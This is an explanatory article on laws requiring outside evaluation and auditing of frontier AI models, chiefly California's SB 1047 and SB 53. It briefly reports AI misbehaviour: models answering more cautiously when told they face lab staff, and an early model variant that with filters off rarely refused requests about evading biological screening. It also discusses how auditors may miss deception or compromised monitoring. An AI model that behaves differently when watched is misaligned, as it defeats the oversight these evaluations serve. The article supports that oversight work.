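# Laws on independent evaluation of frontier AI models

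## What outside evaluation is and what a law can require

Outside evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people who do not work for an AI company examine its model or the company itself. This is still uncommon for the most capable models, whose developers carry out or commission most of the testing themselves and largely decide what the public learns about it. Since 2024, legislators in several US states, Congress and the European Union have passed or proposed rules that would involve outsiders in evaluation. These rules use similar terms ("audit", "evaluation", "third party") for different things.

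### Frontier models and the tests before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The US state laws count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how outsiders should check AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead count any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does. The drawback for legislators is that someone has to test a model's capabilities before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

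Before release, a developer runs the model through sets of tasks meant to show what it can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the model, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI, deception, and the safeguards against misuse. The developer then has to judge whether the results are good enough. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic admitted to "some uncertainty" about its biological assessment and kept the previous version's safeguards. It also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

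Outsiders already take some part in evaluating frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one outside evaluation more fully. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It tested the same underlying model under several configurations, including one without the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges and one with no biological safeguards. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Within those eighteen days, SecureBio reported the problem and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in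 the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a second line of defense.

### Why a developer's own tests may not satisfy others

The clearest reason for outside evaluation is a conflict of interest. A company that decides whether its model is safe enough to sell also profits from selling it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests, or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Even without such pressure, people who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts.

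Selective reporting is harder to see from outside. The developer picks the tests, decides when to stop, and writes up the results. A reader of a system card often cannot tell exactly how a test was run, or whether the company softened or left out a bad result. The results themselves may also be biased. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model was told it was talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when told they were talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a company whose own staff do the testing may see more cautious answers than other users get.

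A company cannot reasonably publish some evidence, such as model weights (the numbers that training produces), customer data, or a detailed account of how someone might misuse the model to make a weapon. An outsider with private access can study this material and publish a conclusion. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" in the post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, but does not mean it as a criticism. The conclusion rests on facts that the published report does not state, so the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and free to report bad news.

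Naming an outside assessor in a system card does not prove that the assessor checked the company's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists providing extra expertise or staff during busy periods among the uses of third-party assessors, and this has little to do with testing those claims. Outside assessors also face the same technical problems as internal ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that third parties could reduce conflicts of interest, but notes that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure are still very hard to build.

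### Testing, verifying and auditing compliance

At least three different activities go by the name of outside evaluation.

Testing a model produces new facts about what it can do, what it tends to do, and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. From here on, "external evaluation" means this kind of testing, such as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Verifying a claim means checking whether something the company has said is true. The claim may be narrow, such as how much computing power a training run used, or broad, such as a conclusion that a model poses little risk of sabotage. The nonprofit METR checked a broad claim when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on sabotage risk. In this kind of evaluation, the assessor works mostly with evidence the company has gathered.

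A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed a rule. The rule may come from a statute or from the company's own frontier AI framework, which is its published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

Brundage and colleagues want one organization to handle all of these, with a lead auditor who brings in specialists. Buck thinks that papers such as theirs conflate generating facts with analyzing evidence, which call for different skills. On this view, the people who try to break into a company's network have no particular reason to work for the organization that writes the overall risk assessment. Subcontracting partly answers this objection. For a legislator, the distinction between these activities matters more than who employs the evaluators, because a statute that requires only one activity will not secure the others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*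 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two rules that show the difference: the EU's Code of Practice has external evaluators conduct model evaluations, while the annual audit in Illinois covers compliance with the requirements in the same section of the law.

A compliance audit and an independent test of the same model can reach very different results. Suppose a company's framework promises to put 200 questions about dangerous pathogens to each new model, and to hold back any model that answers more than half of them correctly. The new model answers 80 correctly. The company records the score, the responsible executive signs, and the model goes on sale. An auditor recounts the score, finds the signature and correctly reports full compliance. A month later, a biologist gives the same model a search tool, spends several days prompting it, and gets dangerous help that the test had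 not revealed. The model was already dangerous on the day of the audit, but the auditor's job was to check that the company had kept its promise, and the company had chosen the questions, the pass mark and the amount of effort put into the test. The audit still has some value, because it would have caught a company that skipped the test.

The European regulator has had powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that its notions of compliance and safety still partly follow the providers' own criteria.

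Brundage and colleagues call the wider problem an "abstraction error", meaning a finding that is right about the part examined but misleading about the whole. An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that chains many small steps together. The public product may be well defended while a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server.

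### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make clear how confident an assessor can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels do not grade safety, so an assessor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the assessor sees | What the assessor can conclude | What may still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
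| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Standard methods turned up no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate (months at least) | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; internal safety arguments; staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up on repetition, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
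| AAL-3, high (several years) | All models, training data and computing records; any process or decision, as it happens | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and short-notice site inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

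The levels differ mainly in how much the assessor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the assessor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the assessor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use, which can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results but probably not determined fraud. AAL-3 covers everything the company does and requires someone other than the company to pay the assessor. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day serve for agreements between the United States and China. They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but call these figures very uncertain.

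According to the paper, the highest level reached in practice by the end of 2025 was AAL-1, and METR's review of the sabotage report was among the first audits to reach it. Most evaluators had only the same access as any paying user. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach for now, possibly until some time in 2027 even with heavy investment. Several of its authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for deeper ones. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports the narrower point that access limits what an assessor can find, concluding from earlier studies that tests confined to a model's outputs tend to miss risks and cannot support a rigorous safety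 assessment.

Outside evaluation changed somewhat during 2026. Charnock and colleagues found in September that in most outside evaluations, the evaluator still sent inputs and read outputs through a programming interface. But by then one person from METR had worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research had worked inside OpenAI for six days. These evaluators had deeper access than AAL-1 assumes, though their engagements were much shorter and narrower than AAL-2 calls for.

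### What a law can do

A legislator who wants more outside evaluation has roughly five tools.

A mandate requires the developer to bring in an outsider, as Illinois does for its annual compliance audit. This guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the check is good. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become box-ticking.

A conditional duty applies only in stated circumstances or allows exceptions, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Its effect then depends largely on who decides whether the condition holds. The condition can be loose, as in the companies' voluntary policies. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to do so "as appropriate".

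A duty to disclose lets a company choose its methods but requires it to tell the public about them. California's SB 53 of 2025 works largely this way. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify what the companies say. The approach is also meant to gather evidence for later laws.

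Official approval shows buyers and regulators which evaluators a government considers competent and independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that would certify models against specific claims or requirements. Approval does not require developers to hire an evaluator, but without it, a promise to be evaluated can mean little. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Desai, whose firm sells accredited assessments, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could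 keep the same promise with checks of very different rigor.

A safe harbor shields people who test models in good faith from legal action. Brundage and colleagues recommend one that applies only if the evaluator follows established good practice, so that evaluators remain liable for careless work.

### Five questions to ask of any such law

A law can set a threshold for required evaluation based on computing power, capability or the developer's revenue. Whether the duty begins only at public release also matters, because a company can use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

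The scope of an evaluation includes both the type of work (testing, verifying or auditing compliance) and the risks examined. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behavior, and omit social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They judge that the EU Code fully covers information security, misuse and unintended behavior, and partly covers social harms.

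A law can limit who may evaluate a model. Desai describes a clearly unsuitable evaluator, a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Evaluators also need to be competent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

Giving evaluators more material does not always help them. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But evaluators who work closely with a company's staff may find it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the plan to place evaluators among employees a recipe for "cultural capture".

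After an evaluation, the developer may have to fix the problem, delay the release, send the report to a regulator, or merely file it. Parts of the report may also be redacted before publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that outside evaluators working inside the company should be free to publish, with redactions allowed for security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material but not for findings that are merely unfavorable. Edwards expects the line between the two to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and a summary or redacted version to the public.

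## California's SB 1047 and its vetoed annual audit

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of very large AI models hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, but the audit clause still matters, partly because Illinois enacted similar wording in 2026.

### Who would have needed an auditor

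The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company also counted as a developer if it fine-tuned an existing covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a model below those figures needed no auditor. Coverage did not depend on the company's revenue, as it does under the later laws in California and Illinois.

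Starting in 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), in June of that year, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so the bill would have covered no existing model.

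Some of the bill's duties would have applied before training began, and others before the developer used the model for anything beyond training and evaluation. A company that kept a powerful model for its own use would have needed an auditor even if it never released the model publicly.

### The audit clause, step by step

From January 1, 2026, the bill would have required a developer to retain a third-party auditor every year to perform "an independent audit of compliance" with the section that listed the developer's duties. The auditor would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not define, and state regulations once they were issued.

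The developer would have had to give the auditor unredacted materials "as necessary" for the audit. The clause did not specify who decided what was necessary. It also did not mention access to staff or to the model, so an auditor who wanted to test the model would have had to argue that it counted as "materials".

The bill then required the auditor to write a report that assessed in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply and listed any failures, with recommendations. The report also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority, and the lead auditor had to sign it.

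The bill required the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General, though the clause set no deadline for either. Redactions were allowed only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law makes confidential. But the developer made the redactions and did not have to explain them, so a reader of the public copy could not have told whether they were justified. The Attorney General could have checked by requesting the full report, but members of the public could not then have obtained it from the Attorney General, because the bill exempted these reports from California's public records law.

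A bad audit report alone would not have stopped a release. The Attorney General could have sued, and a court could have ordered the developer to comply, but the bill mostly limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused injury, death or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For any model that met the bill's $100 million test, that maximum would have been at least $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. A developer that skipped the audit and harmed nobody would probably have faced a court order and legal costs, but no fine.

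### What the auditor had to check

The bill required the auditor to check the developer's compliance with every duty in the section, not just with the company's own promises. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also banned the use or release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

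Duties of this kind would have given an auditor more to judge than a purely procedural audit does. In the earlier example, a pathogen test missed what a biologist with a search tool could get from the model. SB 1047 would have required the protocol to identify tests that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. The protocol would also have had to describe how those tests dealt with changes to the model after training, which the bill defined to include giving the model tools. An auditor could have reported that testing the model without a search tool fell short of reasonable care.

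It is less clear that auditors would have done so. Deciding whether a test for biological risk is good enough takes a biologist, and the bill did not require the auditor to employ one or to test anything. An auditor might also have satisfied the clause by confirming only that the protocol contained the required description. The legislature made one part of the auditor's job easier by requiring each protocol to state its requirements objectively, in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them. Without such a rule, a company can protect itself from an unfavorable audit by writing a vague protocol.

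The bill would also have required the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance each year and describe what he or she had done to verify that compliance.

### Rules and penalties for auditors

The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for these audits by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The rules had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of auditing and be consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A new Board of Frontier Models also had to approve them. The board's nine members were to include experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, as well as someone from the AI industry, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

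The first audits would have been due a year before the deadline for these rules. Until the agency issued them, auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow. The bill itself did not define independence, so it did not expressly exclude an auditor who had helped design the controls under review.

The bill prohibited an auditor from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report. Auditors who broke the audit clause or the state's rules, intentionally or with reckless disregard, could have faced civil penalties of up to $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations. Careless drafting left the limit for an auditor's first violation unclear, because the $50,000 limit for first violations named only the section on operators of computing clusters. The penalty provision also specifically cited the paragraph on publishing the report, which was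 the developer's job, when the drafters almost certainly meant the next paragraph, on false statements. This second error would probably have made little difference, because an auditor who knowingly made a false statement would also have broken the audit clause intentionally.

The bill might also have given auditors some protection. It barred developers from retaliating against employees who took certain concerns to the Attorney General, and its definition of employees included contractors who assess the risk of critical harm.

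### How the clause changed

As introduced on February 7, 2024, *SB 1047* required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", which left the choice of whether to use outsiders largely to them. A developer could also avoid this duty by certifying that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Still, the first version came closer than the last to requiring external evaluation. Developers had to describe how their testing incorporated modifications by "third-party experts" trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, while the final text does not mention those experts.

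The largest change came in June. The bill had directed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made auditing mandatory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee also abolished the exemption for developers that certified their own models as harmless, so the audit requirement would have applied to every covered model. The California Chamber of Commerce, arguing that the bill was unworkable, had called this exemption a "catch-22" because a developer had to claim it before training a model but could not know whether the model qualified until after training.

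The certificate was removed from the bill before the end of the summer. Tech Policy Press (2024) reported that amendments announced on August 15, after discussions with industry, scrapped the Frontier Model Division, which would have accredited the auditors. They also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and reduced the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the annual audit was in its final form by August 22.

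Under the later version, developers would have faced their first audit two years earlier than under the June version. But the lack of a certificate could no longer keep a model off the market, and the bill no longer required a public body to vet auditors before they started work. The June version would have given auditors much more power and much more responsibility for their mistakes.

### Objections to the audit, and the larger fight over liability

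Any early audit mandate faces several practical objections, and SB 1047 was weakest on the lack of settled standards. The legislature left the standards to the Government Operations Agency, which was a reasonable way to avoid writing immature methods into law. But it should then have scheduled the audits to begin after the rules, or at least on the same date.

The supply of auditors was a related problem. The bill passed only sixteen months before the audit duty was to begin. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the privacy committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill, described AI auditing as a "nascent industry" and proposed waiting until 2030 to make audits compulsory. If that much time was needed, SB 1047's date of 2026 was much too early. An early mandate might have drawn new firms into auditing, though there was no accreditation to keep out the weak ones.

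The committee had a stronger reply on cost. In its 2024 analysis, it called the bill's requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models with more than $100 million in computing costs and largely matched what developers already claimed to do. The committee was defending the whole bill, but its argument also applies to the audit. Brundage and colleagues give a rough estimate of $1 million for a moderate-assurance audit, which is around 1 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model. They had a somewhat different kind of audit in mind, but the audit in SB 1047 would have to cost many times more than their estimate for cost to be a serious objection.

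The bill protected trade secrets through redaction and the exemption from public records law. The legislature found that full audit reports might contain proprietary information or details that could threaten public safety. The audit clause did not require auditors to keep information confidential, so developers would presumably have had to require this by contract.

Liability was a separate dispute. The bill would have let the Attorney General hold developers liable for harm, or imminent threats to public safety, from models they directly controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Chamber of Commerce argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. It also objected that requiring developers to be able to shut down their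 models would deter them from releasing models for others to download and modify. The committee responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

Removing the audit clause would not have resolved any of this, because the Attorney General could have sued without an auditor's report. But a report that recorded violations would have been useful evidence in such a lawsuit, so a developer worried about liability had reason to dislike the audit even if it cost very little.

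### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and that could keep pace with the technology.

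Newsom's veto message does not mention the audit clause, so it would be a mistake to cite the veto as a judgment that mandatory audits are unworkable. His main objection, that the bill's threshold could miss dangerous models, does affect the audit indirectly, because the developers of those models would also be exempt from auditing. Updating the computing thresholds annually would have only partly fixed this, since a model that cost less than $100 million to train would have remained exempt however dangerous it was. A clean audit report could arguably also create a false sense of security, but Newsom did not argue this.

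Newsom accepted much of the bill's premise. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that a California-only law might be justified. He named the U.S. AI Safety Institute as an example of evidence-based work. The bill would have required its auditing rules to follow the institute's guidance.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

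## California's SB 53 and the duty to disclose outside evaluation

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier AI, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to tell the public how they use outside evaluators and penalizes them for false statements, but it does not require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2025, the bill would also have required an annual audit.

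### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify".

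The group wanted companies to disclose more, but it also thought that a company can only disclose what it knows. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this argument at length in its July analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). Developers do not fully understand a technology this new and complex, especially when people are adopting it so quickly, so even a completely honest company would leave gaps that outsiders would have to fill.

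The group gave three reasons to expect that outsiders could fill them. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any developer employs. Their backgrounds are also more varied, so they may notice harms that a company's staff would miss. Finally, they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The last reason implies a strict definition of a third party, and the group classed contractors as "second-party" evaluators. A firm that a developer pays to test its model would therefore not have counted as a third party.

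The group also drew on the history of the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. "Transparency alone is insufficient," the group concluded, because companies can distort what the public believes even when evidence is available. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, later quoted this passage against SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Energy companies' internal simulations predicted serious harms, and the group argued that outside assessment could have given policymakers sound evidence to act on. These cases show why the public should not rely on an industry's own account of its risks, but they are weaker evidence that outside evaluation of AI would work today. Commenters on a draft of the report pointed out that AI evaluation lacked settled standards and that evaluators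 had trouble getting access to models.

The group also suggested that a developer that could prove it followed good practices could reduce its exposure to lawsuits, and that public, verified results would push competitors toward better safety measures.

Most of this is an argument for external evaluation, in which many people with different expertise look for risks the developer has missed. But when the legislature acted on that argument, it wrote a provision for a compliance audit.

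### The audit clause of July 2025

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 did not require an audit, but it required detailed disclosure about outside evaluators. A developer would have had to publish the results of risk assessments by third parties under contract. It would also have had to disclose how much access the evaluators got before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and the government.

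On July 16, the privacy committee added the audit requirement, with Wiener's agreement. From January 1, 2030, each large developer would have had to retain an independent auditor at least once a year. The committee chose that date to give the new profession four years to grow. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and argued that government should help create a market for auditors if the economy would not produce one on its own.

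The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol, which the final law calls a frontier AI framework, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The auditor could not have objected to a clear but inadequate promise, as an auditor under SB 1047 could have.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the law, plus any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The auditor would have needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, which SB 1047 did not require. But the clause did not define independence or provide for any public body to approve auditors.

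The developer would have kept the full audit report for five years but would not have had to publish it, even in redacted form. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary", which the bill exempted from public records requests. The Attorney General could have passed the summaries to the Governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. The public would have seen only anonymized, combined information in the Attorney General's annual report, so readers could not have told which company had failed its audit. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented or omitted a material fact could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

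### How the audit disappeared

The audit requirement had probably been removed by September 2. According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee after the July changes, which passed it with amendments on August 29. The amended text followed on September 2. A floor analysis of that text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the privacy committee's list of its July changes but leaves out the audit requirement. A second floor analysis, of the September 5 version, lists the removal of the requirement among recent amendments.

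The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection briefly explained the removal of the audit requirement in its second analysis, dated September 11 and also titled *SB 53* (2025). It listed the removal first among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not identify who had objected to the audit or why. The analyses quote letters in which business groups complain about vague definitions, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and penalties, but not about audits. At least one of those letters responded to the September 5 text, which no longer included the audit, so the letter is weak evidence that the group never objected to it. The committee noted that the audit had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

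By the time the bill passed, it had also lost most of the detailed disclosures about outside evaluators.

| Subject | July 2025 texts | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for using third parties | Whether and how the developer will use them, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" using them |
| Whether outsiders could repeat the developer's assessments | Described in the protocol | No duty to disclose |
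| Third parties' results | Published, if the third party worked under contract | Summarized, if the assessment was part of the developer's framework |
| Third parties' part in assessing a new model | Time and extent of their access before release | The "extent" of their involvement |
| Their independence, and limits on their work | Published | No duty to disclose |
| Annual compliance audit | From 2030 | None |

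The September 5 amendments also dropped contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which left outside testers without them. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

### What a developer must write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) retains two provisions on outside evaluation. Both apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, but doesn't have to disclose anything about evaluators.

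The first provision requires the developer to describe, in its frontier AI framework, how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and how well its safeguards work. The law does not expressly require the developer to use third parties. The privacy committee read the whole bill this way, as requiring companies to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks without setting a standard for doing so.

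The second concerns the transparency report that the developer publishes, usually within a system card, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

A developer that uses no outside evaluators can therefore comply with two short statements. Its framework could state that it relies on its own staff to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and each transparency report could state that no third-party evaluators took part in the assessments. The developer does not have to give a reason, but it cannot leave the subject out, because the law requires the report to cover every item on the list. Readers can then compare the developer with competitors that use outside evaluators, and journalists or customers can ask why it does not.

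The comparison is harder when a company has used outsiders, because the law does not define "third-party evaluators" or specify how to describe the extent of their involvement. One developer might pay a consultant to try the finished product for an afternoon, while another might give an unpaid university team a month with a version that has no safeguards. Both could report that an outside evaluator took part in testing for biological risks. The working group would have classed the consultant as a second party, but the law does not make that distinction.

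A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a powerful model that it uses only internally. It must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law does not require them to mention outside evaluators.

### How the law enforces these statements

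SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a required document in compliant form, failing to report a safety incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow its own framework. The ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

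Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, but the company releases a model that only its own staff have tested. If the company discloses this in its transparency report, the report is evidence that it broke its framework. If it instead claims that outsiders took part, it has also made a false statement. Omitting the subject would make the report incomplete, which is also a violation.

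A competitor that never promised outside testing could release a similar model, report truthfully that no outsiders were involved, and face no penalty. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. A promise to use outsiders "as appropriate", wording that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used in their voluntary policies, would be hard to enforce because the company can usually argue that outside testing was not appropriate. The audit requirement that the legislature removed would at least have made auditors report language too vague to check.

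A company can also withdraw a promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be a good one. Still, the change and the justification become public, and the next transparency report has to disclose how far outsiders were involved. If its earlier promise was specific, the company would find it difficult to abandon outside evaluation without anyone noticing.

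The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the duty to follow the framework, because it applies even to companies that have promised nothing. A developer would be taking a legal risk if it described the consultant's afternoon of work as thorough independent testing. It would probably be safe if it wrote only "external experts contributed to our evaluations", but readers would learn almost nothing from that.

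The law lets companies redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. But companies have little need to redact details about their evaluators, because the law does not require them to include those details.

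The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could face it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs roughly the same amount, so a company that skipped a promised audit of that kind might save as much as it later paid in penalties. However, in a letter that the privacy committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The legislature did not grant that period, but the law partly addresses their objection by requiring the penalty to match the severity of the violation.

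### What companies disclosed in 2026

Some 2026 disclosures go beyond this legal minimum. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra names the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers, though SB 53 does not require developers to name them.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's own report also describes the timing and depth of its access and the weakness it found in an early variant. The July text of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose the time and extent of such access. Under the final law, OpenAI could probably have described SecureBio's involvement by saying only that an outside organization took part in biological testing, without disclosing how deep its access was. The law does require a summary of results, but a company could satisfy that by describing the final model, without mentioning the weakness SecureBio found earlier.

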